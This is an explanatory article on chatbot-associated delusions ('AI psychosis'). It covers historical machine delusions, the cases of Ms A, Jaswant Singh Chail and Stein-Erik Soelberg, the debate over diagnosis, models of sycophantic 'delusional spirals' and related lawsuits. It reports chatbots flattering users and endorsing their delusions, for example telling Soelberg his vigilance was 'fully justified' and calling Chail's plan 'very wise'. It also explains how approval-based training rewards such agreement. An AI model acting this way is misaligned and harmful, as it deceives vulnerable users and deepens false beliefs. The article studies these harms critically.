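People have had delusions about machines for at least 200 years. In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary at London's Bethlem Hospital, published an account of James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed a gang was controlling him with a device called an "air loom". Nielsen and Osler also mention a patient described in 1885, who believed people he called *Stromisten*, roughly "current-men", were using a machine to put disturbing images into his head.

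The Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk wrote the classic study, "On the Origin of the 'Influencing Machine' in Schizophrenia", in 1919. His patients described machines with levers, wires and batteries that could show them pictures and insert or remove thoughts. They usually believed that enemies operated the machines, but could never quite explain how the machines worked. Tausk thought that the belief in a machine came late in the illness, after patients had noticed strange changes in their bodies and thoughts and looked for a cause. Few people now accept his theory that the machine represented the patient's own body, but Kapur describes much the same order, with the experience first and the explanation later.

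Radio, television and webcams later replaced levers and batteries in such delusions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) describes chatbots as an interactive addition to this series. A user today can ask the chatbot what is happening to them, whereas Matthews had to work out by himself what the air loom was doing to him.

People with AI-associated delusions also seem to regard the machine differently from Tausk's patients, who felt that a machine controlled them against their will. Au Yeung and colleagues find no such experiences in the reported chatbot cases, where some users willingly hand over their decisions and even their moral reasoning to the chatbot. This willingness probably makes them harder to help, since a person who believes a machine is tormenting them at least wants it to stop.

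### A woman who looked for her dead brother

A case in San Francisco shows that many of these causes can be present at once. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She was taking the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate, and had never had psychosis or mania. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, this is probably the first such case to be clinically described in a peer-reviewed journal.

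Ms A began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She stayed up another night with the chatbot, giving it more details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also gave her a long list of traces he had left online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

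A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the methylphenidate, gradually withdrew the venlafaxine and tried several antipsychotics. The delusions went away, and she left after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She returned to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and talked to it at length about a developing relationship, "to see if the boy liked me". ChatGPT now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered.

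| Possible cause | Before the first admission | Before the second |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | A 36-hour deficit and another sleepless night | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant and antidepressant | Taking both | Taking both again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Stopped after the first admission |
| Long conversations with ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |
| Encouragement from ChatGPT | Yes | Largely absent |

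The delusion came back with little encouragement, so encouragement can't have been necessary for the second episode. It may still have mattered in the first, because a delusion that has formed once may return more easily. The other possible causes were present both times, so comparing the two episodes can't show which of them contributed.

Other patients have become psychotic under similar conditions without a chatbot. *A Case Study of Acute Stimulant-induced Psychosis* (Henning, Kurtom and Espiridion, 2019) describes a man recently diagnosed with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder whose symptoms probably came from overusing amphetamines. *Psychopathology Related to Energy Drinks* describes an 18-year-old facing exams who smoked cannabis daily and developed delusions after a week of about six energy drinks a day and less than three hours' sleep a night. These cases make it quite plausible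 that Ms A could have become ill without ChatGPT. But she is not reported to have taken more than her prescribed dose, so her stimulant is a weaker explanation than the amphetamines were in the first case.

After reading the chat logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in how the delusions formed. They don't treat it as the only cause, and a psychiatrist who wasn't involved in the case told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that it was unlikely to be the only one. The logs support the conclusion that the chatbot helped shape what Ms A believed. She brought the idea that her brother had left something for her to find, and ChatGPT added the tools that made it sound technically possible. We can't tell from the logs whether she would have become psychotic that night about something else.

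Ms A had also worked with language models and understood the technology well, but that didn't protect her. Her case is a little evidence that explaining chatbots to people won't be enough to protect them.

### A new disorder, an old one or a bad name

Psychiatrists disagree about what to call such cases. The psychiatrist Adrian Preda has tentatively proposed a new clinical syndrome called "AI-induced psychosis", discussed in the Psychiatric News podcast *AI Induced Psychosis*. Au Yeung and colleagues give the arguments on both sides and think the symptoms offer some support for a separate category. Schizophrenia often involves hallucinations, disorganised speech and a loss of interest in other people, whereas the reported chatbot cases mostly involve delusions alone, and the users withdraw from people while talking intensely to the chatbot. The chatbot also helps create the delusion, which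 another group of psychiatrists considers the main difference from earlier delusions about technology, as Dupré (2026) reports in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*.

A named disorder would also have practical benefits. Au Yeung and colleagues point to gaming disorder, which became better known after ICD-11 included it. With agreed criteria, doctors would be more likely to ask about chatbots, and health authorities could count cases as they count the side effects of medicines.

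The argument from symptoms is weaker than it looks because it relies mainly on press stories and case reports. A reporter needs someone who can tell a coherent story and preferably has a readable chat log. People with badly disorganised speech are less likely to have either, so they would rarely appear in these accounts even if such cases were common. Psychiatry also has existing diagnoses for people whose main symptom is a delusion.

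Carlbring and Andersson call AI psychosis a "contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". Nielsen and Osler support this view with the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. Schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease can each lead someone to believe that the neighbours are spying on them. The content of the belief is the same in each case, but a doctor who treated everyone who held it for "neighbour psychosis" would treat at least some of them wrongly. Nielsen and Osler expect the same problem if doctors group patients by whether their delusions involve AI.

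The best hospital data fit this argument. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) lists the diagnoses of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, eight had an unspecified psychosis and six had other diagnoses. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder call for different long-term treatment, so the label "AI psychosis" would be little help to a doctor deciding what to prescribe.

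John Torous and his colleagues have proposed sorting cases by what the chatbot did, and Bergson and colleagues tried this on the same patients. Most were "amplifier" cases, where the chatbot worsened existing symptoms, and in six it was the "object" of the delusion. They classified none as "coauthor" cases, where user and chatbot develop a harmful story together, although supporters of a new disorder emphasise this feature most. But Bergson and colleagues worked from medical notes, and joint authorship would mainly be visible in chat logs. Ms A's case might well have looked like amplification from notes alone.

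Nielsen and Osler also think that the name is misleading. An earlier paper by Au Yeung and others defined AI psychosis so broadly that it covered any psychiatric symptom that began or got worse after intense chatbot use. That would include a man with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps badly but hasn't lost touch with reality. The term "AI-induced psychosis" also names a cause that nobody has established. Nielsen and Osler compare it to "job loss psychosis". People sometimes become psychotic after losing a job, but we don't name the illness after the job loss, because most people who lose their jobs don't become psychotic.

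The name may also do harm, since people who are merely attached to a chatbot may keep quiet about it for fear of being called psychotic. But Nielsen and Osler acknowledge that a frightening name puts pressure on companies, and that more accurate terms might have attracted less attention.

Chatbots could do harm even though the disorder is older than they are. Lung cancer was known before cigarettes became popular, and cigarettes still caused a great deal of it. In *Delusions by design*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) conclude that the evidence so far suggests chatbots reinforce delusions, not that they cause schizophrenia in healthy people. Even if they are right, reinforcement could make a passing suspicion serious enough to put someone in hospital.

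A separate diagnosis would be more convincing if these delusions also ended differently. Psychiatrists already recognise drug-induced psychosis, partly because it usually clears up within weeks of stopping the drug. There would be a similar case for a chatbot-related diagnosis if patients reliably recovered after giving up the chatbot, with no other change. We can't tell from Ms A's recovery, because doctors changed her medication the same week, or from the case of the man in London, who got medication and more sleep as well as restricted access to ChatGPT.

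*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever, a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, and her confusion came and went. A dangerous infection that affects the brain can cause these symptoms, so the doctors had to investigate physical causes as well as psychiatric ones.

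### Jaswant Singh Chail

Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021. He was carrying a loaded crossbow when police arrested him there on Christmas Day. He pleaded guilty in February 2023, and the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before deciding how ill he had been. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the order of events.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
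|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms the plan to kill the Queen |
| February to April | He applies for military and police jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family |
| September | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates a companion called Sarai |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
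| 22 December | Sarai reassures him about acting earlier than planned, and he books a train to Windsor |
| 25 December | Police arrest him |

Chail said his main motive was revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, when British-led troops fired on a crowd of Indians. He had been angry about it since visiting the city in 2018. He also identified with the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*, and called himself Darth Chailus.

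His messages to Sarai show both affection and doubt. After telling the chatbot that he was an assassin, he asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said no. Nielsen and Osler report that the chatbot also called his plan "very wise". On 18 December he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming, and it replied, "I'm an AI…I'm a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real.

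That exchange is close to a textbook example of a belief persisting despite contrary evidence, in this case from the chatbot itself. Hilliard accepted that Chail sometimes tested his beliefs in this way, but found that he didn't accept the results. Chail went on believing that he and Sarai would be together after his death.

Chail told doctors that he had heard a female voice as a child and later three male ones, which may have begun as imaginary comforters after sexual abuse. He thought that Sarai, his Replika chatbot, could be an angel, and that it and the female voice were the same person. He also heard voices in the static from his car radio. Static contains no words, so his mind must have supplied whatever he heard there, much as patients' minds did in earlier decades. Replika, by contrast, produced sentences that other people could read, including answers to questions about his plan.

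Three psychiatrists gave evidence. Dr Hafferty, who had treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had gradually become psychotic and that his judgement was critically impaired. Dr Brown, who took over his care, also diagnosed a first episode of psychosis. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, disagreed. He thought Chail was a lonely, naive young man who could summon his imaginary figures at will and knew that Sarai was a program. In his journal, Chail had called himself "a delusional mad bastard", which Blackwood took as a sign of insight.

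Brown and Blackwood agreed more about the chatbot's influence than about Chail's illness. Brown thought loneliness and depression had made Chail especially vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement, and Blackwood thought its supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. The chatbot could therefore have influenced him whether or not he was psychotic.

Hilliard decided that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and deluded in believing that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But he was sure that Chail had not been psychotic when he applied for the jobs in the spring. He found that the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness". The psychosis had developed later, around what already preoccupied him. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody and five more on licence, and ordered that he stay at Broadmoor until he had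 received the treatment he needed.

Replika can't have given Chail the plan or led him to buy the crossbow, because he already had both when he joined. It could still have affected what he did afterwards. He told Brown that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor", and he couldn't have had that reason for dying in November, at least not in that form. Replika may also have affected when he went, since he booked the train on the day it reassured him about going early, though it's unclear from the remarks which came first.

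It is less certain whether the psychosis or the chatbot came first. Hilliard thought the psychosis could have begun in September at the earliest, but couldn't say exactly when it did. Hafferty and Brown believed Chail was already psychotic while he was making his preparations that autumn. If they were right, he was ill before he started using Replika. If the psychosis began in December, the nightly conversations could have helped to bring it on. Much of the evidence about his earlier state of mind comes from Chail himself, who wrote in his journal that he would remove "the parts of me lying".

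The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. On 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two months after his arrest, he told police that he had remembered this while hiding in the grounds, realised he wasn't a killer and walked out to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

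There are reasons to be cautious about that account. At 8.06 that morning, Chail sent about 30 people a video announcing he was going to kill the Queen. An officer saw him shortly after 8.10, and Chail twice said he was there to kill her. If he had changed his mind, he had done so very recently, and he didn't mention it. But he dropped the crossbow when told to, and he later said he hadn't cared whether the officers shot or arrested him.

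Replika reassured Chail about his assassination plan but, by his account, also produced the sentence that made him give it up. Counting the encouraging and discouraging replies wouldn't show which had more effect, because one remembered sentence may have outweighed weeks of others. To compare their effects, we would need to know what Chail would have done without Replika. He might have gone to Windsor anyway and had no such sentence to remember, or he might have stayed at home because he wouldn't have expected anyone to be waiting for him after death.

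## How a chatbot's agreement strengthens a false belief

Jaswant Singh Chail asked his Replika chatbot whether it thought he was mad, and it said no. That answer was evidence that he was sane only if the chatbot would have replied differently to a man who was mad. Many chatbots agree with their users too readily to provide such evidence, largely because of how companies train them.

### Why training on approval produces agreement

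A model trained partly on what users liked learns to do whatever tends to please them. Accuracy often pleases people, but so does agreement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) notes that users often rate agreeable replies well and engage more with agreeable chatbots.

Suppose 100 people show a chatbot their business plans, and only 20 of the plans are good (these numbers are invented). Seventy per cent of the people who hear praise click thumbs-up, compared with 30 per cent of those who hear criticism. An honest model praises 20 plans and criticises 80, so it gets 14 + 24 = 38 thumbs-up. A model that praises every plan gets 70. Training on those clicks would favour the second model, even though it is wrong about 80 plans and nobody at the company wanted a model that flatters users.

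The effect should be weaker where users soon discover mistakes. If a model praises broken code, the program crashes within a minute and the user clicks thumbs-down. If it agrees with a false belief about a neighbour, the user gets no such signal. In the Claude data described earlier, conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made the model more sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI said that each change in the update, including the thumbs-up signal, had looked beneficial alone, but that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

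OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar flaw. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but that was poor evidence that it wasn't flattering them. The automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, so the company went ahead.

OpenAI withdrew only the update and restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, with some changes meant to reduce sycophancy, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). In OpenAI's own test of prompts designed to elicit flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. Some users complained that the new model had lost too much of its personality, and chief executive Sam Altman promised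 to bring some of it back.

The models of late 2026 are harder to compare. Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous and others, who in 2025 put sycophancy at 50 to 70 per cent across a range of leading models. That test differed from OpenAI's, and companies have since replaced the models in both, so neither figure measures how often current models flatter their users. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks. But the complaints about GPT-5 show that a company can still lose goodwill by making its chatbot less agreeable.

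### What six agreeing replies are worth

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her manager is secretly reading her private messages. She explains her reasons to a chatbot, and it agrees with her six times over an evening.

A 5 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If Nadia counts each agreeing reply as doubling the odds, six replies multiply them by 64:

1/19 × 2⁶ = 64/19, or a probability of about 77 per cent

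She now thinks her manager is probably guilty.

Doubling would be right for an honest adviser who agreed two times in three when such a suspicion was true and one time in three when it was false. But suppose Nadia knows that her chatbot agrees automatically 80 per cent of the time and behaves like the honest adviser only in the other 20 per cent. The chance that it agrees is then:

If the suspicion is true: 0.8 + 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.933

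If the suspicion is false: 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.867

Each agreeing reply now multiplies the odds by 0.933 ÷ 0.867, or about 1.08. Six of them multiply the odds by about 1.56, which raises Nadia's confidence from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent.

A disagreement from this chatbot is as strong evidence as one from a chatbot that is always honest, because this chatbot disagrees only when it is being honest. It is twice as likely to disagree if the suspicion is false, so a single disagreement halves the odds that the suspicion is true and cancels out more than nine agreements. By this reasoning, one of the most informative things ChatGPT told Ms A, the woman looking for her dead brother, was that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. She seems to have given this much less weight than ChatGPT's encouragement.

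The same method shows how much Ben's second chat about the last train should raise his confidence. Suppose he was 90 per cent sure of "10.40" after the first chat. If that time is right, a new chat will repeat it in 95 per cent of cases. If it's wrong, a new chat will still repeat it in 90 per cent of cases, because the model will draw on the same old timetable. The second answer should then raise his confidence only to about 90.5 per cent. A stranger who hadn't used the chatbot might also say "10.40" nine times in ten if it was right, but perhaps only once in 50 if it was wrong. The stranger's agreement should raise Ben's confidence above 99 per cent.

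Nadia's replies may overlap in the same way. If all six restate one judgement, even 8 per cent is too high. Unlike real users, she also knew how often her chatbot agreed automatically.

### A perfect reasoner in a biased conversation

Chandra and colleagues asked whether someone who reasoned perfectly could still talk herself into a falsehood with a sycophantic chatbot. They simulated a user who wonders about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, but the user starts at 50 per cent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

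1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two new facts, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π (the Greek letter pi, here just a label for the level of sycophancy), it gives whatever report best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
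4. The user updates her belief.

She updates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For each possible answer *H*:

new belief in *H* ∝ P(reply, if *H* is true) × old belief in *H*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and she scales the two results so they add up to 100 per cent. The middle term depends on what she thinks the chatbot is like. In the first simulations she wrongly assumes it is impartial, so a report that favours one answer multiplies the odds of that answer by 3/2.

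Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. A user who starts at even odds reaches that level of certainty once the reports favouring the falsehood outnumber the others by 12. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this would be (2/3)¹², or less than 1 per cent, even in an endless conversation.

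A sycophantic chatbot changes the odds as the conversation goes on. If *q* is the user's current belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next report supports it is:

π*q* + 0.4(1 − π)

The first part comes from sycophantic replies, which follow the opinion she states, and the second from impartial replies, which favour the falsehood 40 per cent of the time. If π is 0.5 and she is undecided, the chance that a reply favours the falsehood is 45 per cent, so replies still favour the truth slightly more often. But if a few misleading reports make her 80 per cent sure of the falsehood, that chance rises to 60 per cent. Each report that misleads her makes the next one more likely to mislead her too. At this level of sycophancy, the tipping point is a 60 per cent belief in the falsehood, which she reaches after a single misleading report.

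Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy (π). Even at π = 0.1, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, and they became more common as π rose. At π = 1, when the chatbot always supported whatever the user had just said, half of the conversations ended in a catastrophic spiral. The chatbot wasn't steering the user toward any particular belief, so her final belief depended largely on the opinions she happened to state early on.

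They also tested a chatbot that made up claims at random instead of matching them to the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every level above zero. This is good evidence that, within the model, agreement adds to the harm done by false information. A random falsehood pushes the user towards the truth as often as away from it, and her next message doesn't influence the next falsehood.

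### Making the chatbot truthful, or warning the user

As a first remedy, Chandra and colleagues stopped the chatbot from inventing anything, though it could still choose which of the two true facts to mention. This led to fewer spirals but didn't eliminate them, and their rate still rose with sycophancy.

This happens because the chatbot can choose which fact to mention. Each fact favours the truth more often than not, but at least one of the two favours the falsehood 64 per cent of the time. When the user states the false opinion, a sycophantic chatbot can therefore usually find a true fact that supports it, whereas an impartial one would mention such a fact only 40 per cent of the time. With more facts to choose from, the sycophantic chatbot would nearly always find one. A chatbot that searches the web and cites genuine sources could mislead in the same way.

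The second remedy was to warn the user. In these simulations, she knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but not how sycophantic this one is. She starts by treating every level of sycophancy, π, as equally likely, then uses the chatbot's replies to estimate both π and the answer to her question. She learns to discount the replies if they keep matching her own opinions.

The warning helped a great deal, lowering the rate of spirals at every level of sycophancy (π). The rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined at 0.6 and above because extreme flattery is easy to detect. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to distinguish from an honest one that has found several facts that support the same side.

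Oddly, when the remedies were combined, the warned user was more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that could make up false ones. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection leaves fewer statistical traces than invention. They compare the problem to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing which evidence to present, even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

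The warned user's risk is limited, however. If her picture of the chatbot is correct, it follows from the laws of probability that she will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in no more than about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers equally likely. The rate is much higher, up to half of all conversations, for the user who wrongly thinks that the chatbot is impartial. She reasons perfectly but from a false premise, and many people would hesitate to call her reasoning ideal. Even a small risk matters when very many people take it, and Chandra and colleagues quote Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

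### How real users differ from the simulated one

Real users differ from the model's simulated user in several ways, some of which make them more vulnerable. The simulated user gets new facts in every round, but a real chatbot often rewords what it has already said, and a person may count the rewording as more evidence. The simulated user also knows exactly how much weight to give each fact, while someone who hasn't slept and sees meaning in number plates may take a coincidence for proof.

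Warnings may also work less well on real people. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted or welcomed it. One participant said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling, according to press reports of their chats.

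Other differences from the simulation protect real users. Few people start out 50 per cent sure that they live in a false universe. If Nadia, who starts at 5 per cent, replaced the simulated user, the reports favouring her suspicion would have to outnumber the others by 19 instead of 12. The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or doctors, and never takes a break from the chatbot. For most people, those outside sources would probably stop a spiral early, which may be why isolation appears in so many of the reported cases.

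The simulations therefore show that sycophancy could produce a spiral without any fault in the user's reasoning, but not how often it does. The simulated chatbot is also simpler than a real one, because each reply depends only on the user's latest opinion and the new facts, not on what the chatbot said earlier.

### Four paths of influence in 19 users' chats

A chatbot's earlier replies seem to matter a great deal, judging by chat logs from people who had delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people's chats. Most of the participants whose model was known had used GPT-4o. They were recruited through the Human Line Project and media contacts. A language model labelled 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

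Mehta and colleagues then built a statistical model to predict each message's label from the earlier ones. In the model, a delusional message raises the odds that later messages are delusional, and this effect fades with every turn. They estimated the effect's strength and half-life (the number of turns it takes to lose half its strength) for four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each of them to their own later messages. In the table, "average influence" is the combined effect of all earlier messages on that path. Strength and average influence are on a logarithmic scale, where 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

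| Path | Strength | Half-life, in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users' delusional messages had the strongest immediate influence, making a delusional reply much more likely, but this effect almost vanished within a few turns. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it exceeded the user's influence on the chatbot. Even so, it too lost half its strength in less than one turn.

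On average, the chatbots' influence on their own later replies was by far the largest, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional reply. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, it raised those odds more than sevenfold. Users' influence on their own later messages had a similar strength and half-life, but its average effect was much smaller, partly because users endorsed delusions about half as often as the chatbots did and so had fewer earlier endorsements to influence them.

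Effects that fade slowly can accumulate. By these estimates, if a chatbot endorses a delusion in reply after reply, the combined effect on its next reply grows to about four times that of a single endorsement. The user's effect on the chatbot fades quickly, so the same calculation gives only about 1.3 times for repeated messages from the user. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps spinning by itself after the user starts it.

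They also tested the simpler idea that chatbots merely echo their users. When they removed the path from chatbot to user, the model predicted the messages significantly less well. This is evidence against pure echo, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots changed anyone's mind, because one event can help to predict another without causing it. For example, if user and chatbot are both discussing a secret code, both will probably keep producing delusional messages until the subject changes, and part of this pattern may appear in the statistics as influence.

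The labels add to the uncertainty. The labelling model read the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional message from the user might have made it more likely to label the reply delusional too. About a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not delusional according to the majority of three human raters. Everyone in the sample had also already had a bad experience, so the estimates may not apply to other people. A controlled experiment would provide stronger evidence, but as Mehta and colleagues say, it would be unethical to provoke delusions to study them.

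### Why long conversations and memory make correction harder

A chatbot's earlier replies probably influence its later ones, because they are part of the text the model continues. If the chatbot has told a user that a code is real, its later replies are likely to treat the code as real, even if the user has said nothing delusional in between.

A chatbot could therefore stop flattering its users and still sustain a delusion by being consistent. Mehta and colleagues point out that researchers are working to make models more consistent, which is usually an improvement. A user planning a holiday over 40 messages, for example, doesn't want the chatbot to forget the dates. But in a delusional conversation, the chatbot needs to be able to say that its earlier replies were wrong.

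They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after giving a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. A test that sends a delusional message to a fresh chat can't measure recovery. It would also miss gradual changes. Some conversations in these logs seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and turn into real belief, and Ms A's request for "magical realism energy" may have started a similar change.

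Starting a new chat should help, because the model no longer has its old replies to continue. But a chatbot with memory may bring some of them back. If it has stored a note that the user "is decoding a hidden message", a new conversation starts from that premise, even on an unrelated topic. OpenAI reported after the April 2025 episode that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. Mehta and colleagues didn't measure the effect of memory across chats, so their results don't show how much of the reinforcement carries over into a new one. Someone who wants an independent answer would do well to switch memory off first or, better still, ask a person.

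### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT and posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through the conversations. Both their estates have since sued OpenAI.

In the best-known exchange, Soelberg asked ChatGPT to go through his evidence with him "and you tell me if I'm crazy". The New Daily's *ChatGPT sued over alleged murder-suicide involvement* quotes the reply as "You're not crazy. Your instincts are sharp, and your vigilance here is fully justified." ChatGPT added that what he had described fitted a "kill attempt".

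Soelberg was asking for a check on his own judgement, which was sensible. But "you're not crazy" is useful only from a source that would sometimes say "I think you may be ill". ChatGPT had given Ms A the same assurance in a very different situation. Both were losing touch with reality, so the assurance was very weak evidence about the state of either.

The evidence for what else ChatGPT told Soelberg varies in quality. The table draws mainly on two news reports. Collins and colleagues covered the suit by his mother's estate for the Associated Press, and Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes both complaints.

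| What ChatGPT reportedly told him | Where the report comes from |
|---|---|
| He wasn't mentally ill, people were conspiring against him, and he had a divine purpose | His public videos |
| His suspicions were right that a printer was spying on him and that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him | A press report that doesn't specify its source |
| He could trust nobody except ChatGPT, and names on soda cans were threats | The complaint by his mother's estate |
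| He had computer chips in his brain | The complaint by his own estate |
| He should end his mother's life | His own estate alleges encouragement, but the public chats contain no specific conversation about killing her or himself |

The complaint by Adams's estate relies partly on conversations that Soelberg posted online, so where it matches his videos, it may only be repeating them. Soelberg also chose what to film, and he had little reason to include any advice from ChatGPT to see a doctor. The estate alleges that ChatGPT never gave such advice, but also says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history, so the estate may have no way to know.

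Both estates accept that Soelberg was vulnerable. His mother's estate says he was already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o, and his own says ChatGPT expanded on a delusional world he "was more than ready to believe". His mother's estate also alleges that the chatbot accepted "every seed" of his delusional thinking and built it into a universe. This resembles the pattern in the chat logs, where the user introduces an idea and the chatbot keeps it going. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the plaintiffs blame both ChatGPT's memory features and its sycophancy for deepening his psychosis.

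The public conversations make it likely that ChatGPT strengthened the beliefs of Adams's son, or at least gave him reasons to dismiss anyone who doubted them. Those beliefs matter because a man who thinks his mother is trying to poison him is in a very different position from one who merely finds her irritating. The son's estate alleges that Adams would be alive if he had never used ChatGPT, but none of this establishes that, and the public conversations can't show what would have happened otherwise.

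In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Adams's estate claims that the company instructed GPT-4o not to challenge false premises. It also claims that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release the model a day before a Google product, and that Altman personally overrode safety objections. The estate is suing Microsoft too, alleging that it approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

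OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it would review the filings, but it didn't respond to the allegations in that first statement. It said it was continuing to improve ChatGPT's training to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support. It had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

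### Where the two cases stand

Adams's estate, whose executor is First County Bank, sued in a California state court in December 2025. In February 2026, a judge granted a request to coordinate the estate's case with 11 others against OpenAI, as San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records. OpenAI supported the request, and the bank and the father of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a judge was assigned to handle them together.

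That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that its design is defective, for instance because it puts emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

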